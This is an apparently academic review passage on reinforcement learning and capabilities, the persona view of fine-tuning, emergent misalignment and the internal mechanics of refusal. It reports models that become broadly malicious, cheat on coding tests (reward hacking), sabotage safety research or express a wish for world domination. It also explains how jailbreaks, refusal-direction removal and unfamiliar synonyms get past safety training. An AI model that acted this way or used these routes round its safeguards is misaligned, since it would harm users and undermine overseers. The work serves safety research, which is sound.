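Several studies from 2026 support the elicitation view for short training runs. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. When they gave the base model 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29. But 23.5% of its individual tries were correct, so the result provides little evidence about problems at the edge of what a model can do.

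Du and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to examine a similar model. Reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. When the researchers added these features to the base model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after training. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

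In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues made the Olmo 3 7B base model begin every answer with two tokens that together encode a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The base model's weights had not changed, so a large rise in a test score can't by itself be evidence of a new capability.

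They traced the effect to midtraining, where "Okay" opened 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples. They then retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of midtraining data. When required to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text.

This is good evidence that the base model had the reasoning ability before reinforcement learning began. But its training had already included many worked solutions. Whether such a skill comes from pretraining or later training depends partly on whether midtraining counts as pretraining.

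### Results that point to expansion

Agents may be different, because a task with several steps gives training more to improve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest type of question requires two searches in order. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film. They measured success at different numbers of tries and with different limits on the rounds of searching in each try.

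With one try, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original on these questions, at 33.5% against 36.3%. With 64 tries and up to five rounds of searching, it solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77, a gain of five questions and a loss of one. This reverses the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results, but the numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each agent solved three that the other missed, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

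The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and the imitating model solved one that the agent missed. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless explain the improvement by saying that training made the model more likely to use strategies it already used sometimes.

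A curriculum gives a larger effect. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves, for a simple arithmetical reason. An answer with reward r_i, in a group with average reward r̄, gets an advantage (its weight in the update) of

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where σ is the spread of the rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, all the rewards are 0 and so is their average. Every advantage is then 0, and the problem has no effect on the weights through the reward.

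In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they used 256 tries per problem to find the current limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

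Later training clearly added something here, but some of it came from the teacher, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. It also shows why the two ways of framing the dispute can lead to different answers. Sixty worked solutions contain very little information compared with a pretraining corpus, so the change might count as superficial when measured in bits. But it let the models solve problems that they had failed in 256 tries before the training.

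*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can add capabilities without a teacher model, because errors compound across steps. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%, so a moderate improvement in simple skills makes a full solution about 70 times as likely.

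They tested this with invented algebraic systems, so that the models could not have seen the problems in pretraining. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these chains in all 128 tries. After training, they could solve 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on these was about 60%.

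Wang, Li and colleagues call this a new capability. Defenders of the elicitation view can answer that the base model had a small chance of succeeding all along. In the five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance per try has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, and about 91% in 1,000. The two sides agree on how the probabilities changed but disagree about whether a 0.24% success rate counts as having the capability.

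### Why failure in k tries does not prove absence

Zero successes in k tries set only an upper limit on the chance of success. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 64 failures the true rate could still be nearly 5%, and after 128 it could be 2.3%. These limits apply only to the prompt, sampling settings and problems tested, and the two-token opening shows how much a better prompt can change the results.

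*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives an example in which this uncertainty mattered. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, which were moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Some models also saw 100 or 300 examples combining the two. Qu then trained the models on combined problems with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they solved new combined problems in a single try before and after reinforcement learning, with the later figures averaged over three runs.

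| Combined examples seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All the models in the top row could do each operation alone almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 combined test problems in 64 tries each. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never earned a reward, but Gemma did learn. Qu checked Gemma's training problems and found that, before training, it had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries. That could be as rare as one success in 20,000 tries, and at that rate, 9,600 tries on the test problems would more likely than not produce no successes.

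Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them common. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, training may or may not find the combination. If it lacks one of the skills, it will probably need examples first.

This explains most of the conflict between the studies, although Qu's experiment covers only small models and an artificial task. The explanation fits both Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, where the base models already produced full solutions, and the gains that Wang, Li and colleagues found by improving single steps.

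### Why a sparse change can still be a deep one

Another argument for the elicitation view is that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference methods such as DPO. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85% to 94% after imitation training. When they repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

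A change that leaves most weights alone is called sparse, but a sparse change need not be superficial. In a model with 8 billion weights, 5% to 30% is between 400 million and 2.4 billion weights. The changed weights were also spread evenly over nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the KL penalty had little effect on sparsity, and a model trained without it showed the same even spread. This is evidence against the suggestion, drawn from Lee and colleagues' work on toxicity, that dropping the penalty would leave more concentrated changes.

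The sparsity may be partly an effect of rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Small updates can disappear in that format.

A sparse update is also different from a low-rank one, which may change every weight in a matrix but only along a few independent directions. LoRA, the usual low-rank method, keeps the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and eight directions, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zhai and colleagues trained their search agent with LoRA.

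Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates that were sparse but had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The high rank is weaker evidence of a deep change than it sounds, because rank counts every direction equally, however small the change along it. Even a random update to 5% of a large matrix's entries would normally have almost full rank.

Small changes to the text a model writes can also have large effects. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, and nearly doubled the length of the answers.

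Forcing only the opening word, "Alright", brought accuracy to 13.2%, so most of the gain on these harder problems came from choices later in the solution. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers more strongly gave no consistent improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that each substituted token alters everything the base model writes after it. A few changed decisions can therefore redirect a whole solution, and we can't tell from their number whether the skill behind them is old or new.

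### What an audit of the base model can establish

If an auditor gives a base model 64 tries at each of a set of dangerous tasks and sees no success, the final model may still be able to do them. Reinforcement learning might make a rare success common, as it did for Gemma, or improve the separate steps of a long task until the whole becomes feasible. Distillation might add methods from a stronger model. Rare successes could become common even if the elicitation view is entirely correct, so the auditor has to allow for that possibility before the dispute is settled.

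A base model's failures therefore do not show what the finished model will be unable to do, and a developer has to repeat the tests after every substantial stage of training. Testing the component skills separately would give earlier warning, since a model that performs every step of a dangerous task fairly well may need only a little more training to perform them all in a row. These tests can also miss skills that a model has. Some of Qu's models were trained on the second operation only within combined problems. They scored 0% or 1% on that operation alone, yet used it correctly in complete solutions.

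Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest another way to frame the audit, using task complexity. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would measure how much information the model contains about an unsafe task. If it contains little, the release does not make the task much easier. In practice, nobody can estimate how long a program for the task would have to be without the model. Any measured length with the model is only an upper limit, so a long program does not prove that the model is safe.

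## The view that fine-tuning selects a character, so small changes reach far

The third view is mainly about propensities, whereas the disputes about wrappers and new skills concern capabilities. A base model can write as many different people, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument depends on who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call each of these speakers a persona, or character, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes which character the model writes as when it answers a user. They credit the idea to earlier work from 2022 onwards.

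### From examples to a character

An AI assistant works by continuing a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. A base model can already roughly do this if the prompt opens with sample conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning then fills in what the Assistant is like.

*The persona selection model* formally describes fine-tuning as a change in probabilities. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over characters. Each fine-tuning example, a prompt x with an answer y, then counts as evidence about the Assistant and shifts weight toward characters who would answer x with y and away from those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the wording of a prompt still affect which character answers.

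If this updating followed the rules of probability exactly, the weight of a character c after n examples would be

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, c).

Suppose every training example is code with a security hole the user did not ask for, and that only three characters are possible. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Character | Chance of adding a hole | Weight at start | After 1 example | After 3 | After 10 |
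|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 97% | 60% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| Careless | 20% | 2.9% | 36% | 52% | under 0.1% |
| Malicious | 60% | 0.1% | 4% | 48% | over 99.9% |

A malicious programmer would probably also give bad advice about medicine or money, so a model that has shifted towards this character should behave worse on those subjects, even though no training example mentioned them. If the user had asked for the security holes, say for a class, all three characters would have supplied them about equally often, and training would not have shifted the model towards any of them. The view therefore predicts that training on the same code can have very different effects, depending on the request that comes before it.

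Real fine-tuning does not follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also accept that fine-tuning can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling a tool. The model would learn these as things the Assistant knows how to do.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the view comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained unrequested security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were malicious, as were 6% of answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley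 and colleagues presented the vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not produce the effect.

Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. The character view correctly predicts its direction, as well as the result with the security course. But the effect is smaller than the formula predicts. After 6,000 examples, an exact reasoner would be practically certain of malice, yet most of the model's answers stayed normal.

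A reader in the discussion of *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory would also have seemed correct if the training had left the model's other behaviour unchanged. A defender of the theory replied that the training examples look stranger than ordinary carelessness. The defender estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file.

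This disagreement depends on how often each kind of programmer adds security holes. In the invented table, careless programmers start out 29 times as common as malicious ones, but a malicious author becomes the more likely one within a few examples because malicious programmers add holes three times as often. If both added holes equally often, the ratio would stay at 29 to 1. Nobody had measured those rates in pretraining text before the experiment, so emergent misalignment fits the theory, but the theory had not made a prediction that the experiment could have refuted. The critic conceded that another of Betley and colleagues' results is harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states.

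### Bad characters inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the areas produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

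They then repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and found about as much emergent misalignment as before. This is evidence against explaining the effect as the loss of a safety wrapper, because that version didn't have one.

The researchers looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then added each one to the model's activations or subtracted it. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

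Wang and colleagues selected the features for this kind of control, so what the features represent is more informative than their effect on behaviour. Most of the top ten concern sarcasm, fiction or unpleasant speakers, though the researchers searched only for features that changed the model's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they retrieved stories about villains and domination.

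Nadaf looked for the character in an instruction-tuned model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a few directions that reflect who is speaking, and the directions from four unrelated topics overlapped over 600 times as much as random ones would. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing.

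Two facts weaken this result. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked by blocking that learning, not just by keeping the behaviour from spreading. And Nadaf's own runs on Betley and colleagues' code did not reproduce the contrast that started this research. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

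### Why a small change can reach far

The weight changes can be tiny. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears even with a rank-1 adapter. This is LoRA restricted to a single direction, and it trains only 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

People who hold the character view can accept that fine-tuning changes little. Choosing one character out of a million takes only about 20 bits if pretraining has already taught the model to write as all of them. But if the model uses its representation of the speaker in everything it writes, a slight change to that representation will affect answers on every subject. On the wrapper view, a small, localised change should have effects only near the training examples, whereas on the character view we can infer almost nothing about a change's reach from its size. The same applies to good behaviour. For example,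 in *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found that training a model towards a few chosen traits also made it less likely to show opposing ones.

Small changes might also reach far without selecting a character, if the weights that serve the narrow task happen to govern other behaviour as well. Nadaf tested this explanation by dividing a fixed number of bad examples among four subjects. This produced more broad misalignment than the effects of separate training runs and greater variety could together explain. The character view predicts this result, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is less likely to be merely ignorant of one.

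It is still unclear why training doesn't settle on something narrower, such as a habit of writing insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* cites an argument that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that the narrow training damaged answers to some questions more than others, and that the model's activations beforehand partly predicted which ones.

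### How predictable the spread is

If behaviour spreads in a regular way, a developer could estimate the damage in one area from measurements in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users on legal or medical questions, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other areas. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

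Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in).

p_in is the rate in the area of training, p_out is the rate in another area, and Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the relation becomes a straight line. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For example, with β = 0.8 and α = −0.5, rates of 16%, 50% and 84% in training would correspond to about 10%, 31% and 62% elsewhere.

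A single line for each pair of areas fitted all five models well. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. The median share of variation explained was 94% for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or the amount of training mostly moved a model along its line, so less spread came with less learning.

The choice of which layers to train made more difference. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. When they trained the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63, and when they trained the last three it was 0.37. Training late layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of areas tested for unsafe advice. So training can be made to produce a narrower change, at least in part. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and flattery was about as common in new areas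 as in the training area.

These lines are useful, but they aren't strong evidence for characters, because earlier research found the same kind of line for the accuracy of classifiers, which nobody attributes to a character. A developer also needs measurements from other models in both areas before using a line, so the method cannot predict behaviour in an untested setting.

The prompt used during training also affects how far a change spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default character, which influences its behaviour under all prompts, and local characters that particular prompts bring out. If so, the effects of training under a prompt close to the default should spread widely, while those of training under an unusual prompt should stay mostly within similar prompts. They taught two models four habits, including flattery,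 cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). They then measured narrowness, the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

Training had narrower effects when a prompt's activations were further from the default prompt's before training. The average correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first and a third in the second. Zhao and colleagues also intervened directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it did under the default one, then teaching it to flatter users under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Part of that drop may not depend on the default character, because matching the playful prompt to an unrelated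 "amnesiac" one also lowered narrowness, to 14.0 points.

### Cheating without becoming malicious

Reinforcement learning often rewards cheating, for example when a model passes a coding test without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and it's probably the most realistic way for a developer to train in bad behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, reports that training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking for the cheating during training removed this effect, just as asking for insecure code for a security course did.

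Misalignment spread much less in other experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. The training still had some effect beyond the coding problems, making the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Later reinforcement learning runs on two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, gave a clearer negative result. The models trained on varied coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, without being told how in advance. They learned to cheat reliably and also cheated on some new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But the training made essentially no difference on tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious users.

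The same two models become broadly misaligned after imitation training on bad examples, so they have the characters in question. The researchers also tried to provoke broad misalignment by telling the models during training that reward hacking was forbidden and evil. On the character view, cheating despite such an order shows worse character than cheating without one, but the models still did not become broadly misaligned.

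Using reinforcement learning doesn't prevent narrow training from causing broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice, it became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Anthropic's experiment also differed from the open-model runs because its researchers first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat, which may have linked cheating with bad character. Another possibility is that passing a test by a trick fits a programmer who cuts corners rather than the kind of malicious person who would give harmful medical advice. That explanation would reconcile the result with the theory, but it was proposed after the result was known.

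The size of the effect after imitation training is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. It also reports that differences in answer length accounted for much of the almost immediate cure that a few good examples seemed to produce in a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick cure after about 120 examples of secure code, a result worth checking for the same length effect.

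### What counts as a character

The theory is hard to test partly because researchers define a character differently. For Marks and colleagues, it is something like a person in a story, with beliefs and goals. Mukherjee and colleagues count any consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe, and Zhao and colleagues measure the average activation that a prompt produces. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls the idea of a malicious persona vague and objects that the evidence for it relies on subjective choices about how to manipulate a model's activations. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice, so their results don't point to one evil character.

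The theory also doesn't specify when the context will override the trained character, so it can explain why safe behaviour carries over to a new situation or breaks down there, but it can't predict which will happen. According to Marks and colleagues, one kind of jailbreak, a prompt filled with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests, works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys everything. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, neither the context nor the trained character always prevailed. They trained a model to accept every harmful request, and an instruction to refuse such requests lowered its acceptance rate only to 26.2%. A malicious instruction raised the rate of the model without this training from zero to 76.1%.

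Some failures may not involve a change of character. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string contains any information about the Assistant. They suggest that it disrupts the model's portrayal of the character, much as drink might disrupt an author's writing. If so, a developer could select the right character and some inputs could still make the assistant fail.

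Fine-tuning can also change what a model writes for characters other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless mathematics task and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the outcome that led to the mathematics task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This could mean that the Assistant's preferences leak into other characters, or that fine-tuning has given the model preferences that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle which explanation is right. They expect that much longer fine-tuning would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Developers greatly increased fine-tuning during 2025, but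 Marks and colleagues saw no sign that year that their theory had become a worse guide to behaviour.

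## Where safety training acts inside the model

On the wrapper view, safety training should make a small change inside the model that takes effect only when the model detects a harmful request. The character view implies a broader change that influences everything the Assistant writes, including the middle of a long answer. Researchers have tested these expectations by examining weights and activations, and by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model word by word.

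### A small model that learns to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) treats a request as a task applied to an object. Often neither part is harmful alone, so a model has to consider the combination. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not.

They built an artificial language with this property. An object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols from an artificial grammar. Each of 12 task symbols stands for a rule that replaces each symbol in the string with another, and each input specifies two such tasks in a row. Ten of the task symbols appeared in the safety training. Eight of those ten tasks were safe for a mostly harmless group of objects, but only two were safe for a mostly dangerous group.

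Jain and colleagues first trained a model with about 3 million weights to carry out all the tasks. They then used safety training to teach it to keep obeying safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a null symbol, representing a refusal. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each at two learning rates. Their version of unlearning makes the preferred output more probable and the unwanted one less probable.

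By every method, the model learned to refuse at least 99.6% of unsafe inputs and still got at least 98.6% of safe ones right.

### Writing in directions the old weights did not use

After safety training, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues examined how safety training changed the weights of individual layers. A layer multiplies its incoming activations, *a*, by a matrix *W*. Safety training adds Δ*W* to that matrix, so the result becomes *Wa* + Δ*Wa*.

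The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. The left null space, its counterpart on the output side, consists of directions that the matrix cannot produce from any input. Jain and colleagues found that the outputs of ΔW lie mostly in these directions.

A tiny example shows why that would be useful. Suppose that a layer receives two numbers, x for the subject of a request and y for how dangerous the combination of task and object is, and that

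W(x, y) = (x, 0) and ΔW(x, y) = (0, 3y).

A safe request with the values (2, 0) gives (2, 0) both before and after safety training. An unsafe request with the values (2, 1) gives (2, 0) before training and (2, 3) after. The second output number was always zero before training, so later layers can use it as a signal to refuse without disturbing anything else. In the trained models, ΔW similarly had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones.

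The measurements concern directions in which the old matrix produced no output. Later layers must respond to the new signal in those directions, or the model wouldn't refuse. The paper's summary describes the change as aligning unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights, which might wrongly suggest that the next layer ignores them.

Part of the measured effect would occur by chance. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so W can produce at most 192 of the 768 independent output directions. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length (the square root of 576/768) outside those. Jain and colleagues' comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, because that training produced a change that stayed closer to the old directions.

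### Turning the change up and down

If ΔW really carries the refusal behaviour, adding more or less of it should make the model refuse more or less. Jain and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with

W + αΔW,

where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. As they raised α from 0 to 1.5, the clusters moved steadily apart. Going past 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss on safe inputs. The DPO and unlearning models did not gain in this way. This is better evidence than the clusters alone, because the researchers changed the weights and saw the behaviour follow. It also fits the wrapper view, since they could adjust refusal while leaving the model's other work almost unchanged.

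They repeated some of the tests on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts that each paired a task with an object. The chat versions separated the two kinds of prompt, but the Llama-2 base model did not. Moving the weights from base Llama-2 towards the chat version, and beyond it, again increased the separation. Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training. The difference between the base and chat versions includes everything the model learned after pretraining, so we can't attribute it all to safety training.

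### Unsafe inputs that look safe inside the model

Two of the 12 task symbols never appeared in the safety data, but each was an exact synonym of one that did, much as a request in Kannada can mean the same as one in English. Jain and colleagues tested unsafe inputs in which one of the input's two task symbols was missing from the safety data. The last two columns of the table show how accurately the models carried out unsafe tasks.

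| Method and learning rate | Refusal, familiar symbols | Obedience, familiar symbols | Obedience, one new symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, medium | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Supervised, small | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |
| DPO, medium | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| DPO, small | 100% | 40.7% | 93.6% |
| Unlearning, medium | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning, small | 99.9% | 31.2% | 92.3% |

The activations for these inputs were close to those for safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them. In the two-number example, y would stay at 0 even though the request was dangerous. The models had learned what the new symbols meant in pretraining, but the safety training did not use that knowledge. Safety training had also made the models' output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, yet refusal still failed completely when a synonym was unfamiliar.

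The scores in the first and middle columns must come from different contexts, because a model that refuses 99.8% of the time can't obey 51.6% of the time in the same circumstances. The obedience test most likely supplied the correct earlier symbols of the answer before asking for each new one. If so, a model that almost never began an unsafe answer often continued one that was already under way, and this weakness was greater with supervised training than with the other methods.

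Results from a model with 3 million weights and an invented language may exaggerate the problem. Large models can represent the same idea in similar ways across languages, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a single internal signal for refusal works across languages. But a shared signal helps only if the unfamiliar request activates it, so behavioural tests are needed to measure how often large models fail in this way.

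### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in a model's activations. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models complied with many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and their other abilities changed little. Adding more of it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one model that declined to list the benefits of yoga.

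This is strong evidence that harmful capabilities survive safety training in these models. It also fits what Jain and colleagues found in their artificial setting, where a single direction accounted for 62% of the spread among unsafe inputs, by one measure, and only 12% among safe ones. Many layers can contribute to a single direction in the activations, so the finding is compatible with the earlier result that DPO made tiny changes throughout a model.

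Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues, cited in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated.

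Yet when Joad and colleagues strengthened any of the 11 directions, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the pattern was nearly the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. This may be partly because the directions overlap. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving the activations ten units along one direction also moves them five units along the other. Joad and colleagues also found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to particular styles.

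Removing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. Refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. A single direction therefore doesn't control all refusals, although it comes close to controlling refusals of harmful requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply with a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this distinction with an intervention. Strengthening a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model internally classified the instruction as harmful.

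*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the two directions to examine successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Requests disguised as code activated both directions only weakly, as the "looks safe" account predicts. Role-play prompts still activated the harmfulness direction, but activated the refusal direction only weakly. Requests reworded to sound innocent activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, and the model still complied. The "looks safe" account therefore explains only some jailbreaks, and an active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

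Chua and colleagues then measured the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote, strongly for the role-play and reworded requests and moderately for those disguised as code. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because they found the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, which also differ in subject. The signal could partly reflect subjects such as weapons or fraud.

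*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another reason to think the information is usable. When the marker that opens the assistant's turn was inserted again midway through a harmful answer, the model went back to refusing. The model evidently had enough information to refuse by then, but its ordinary training had not taught it to use that information so late in an answer.

### The first few words of an answer

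Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far safety-trained models differ from their base models at each position in an answer. They took 330 harmful instructions x, each with a harmful answer y, and calculated for every position k

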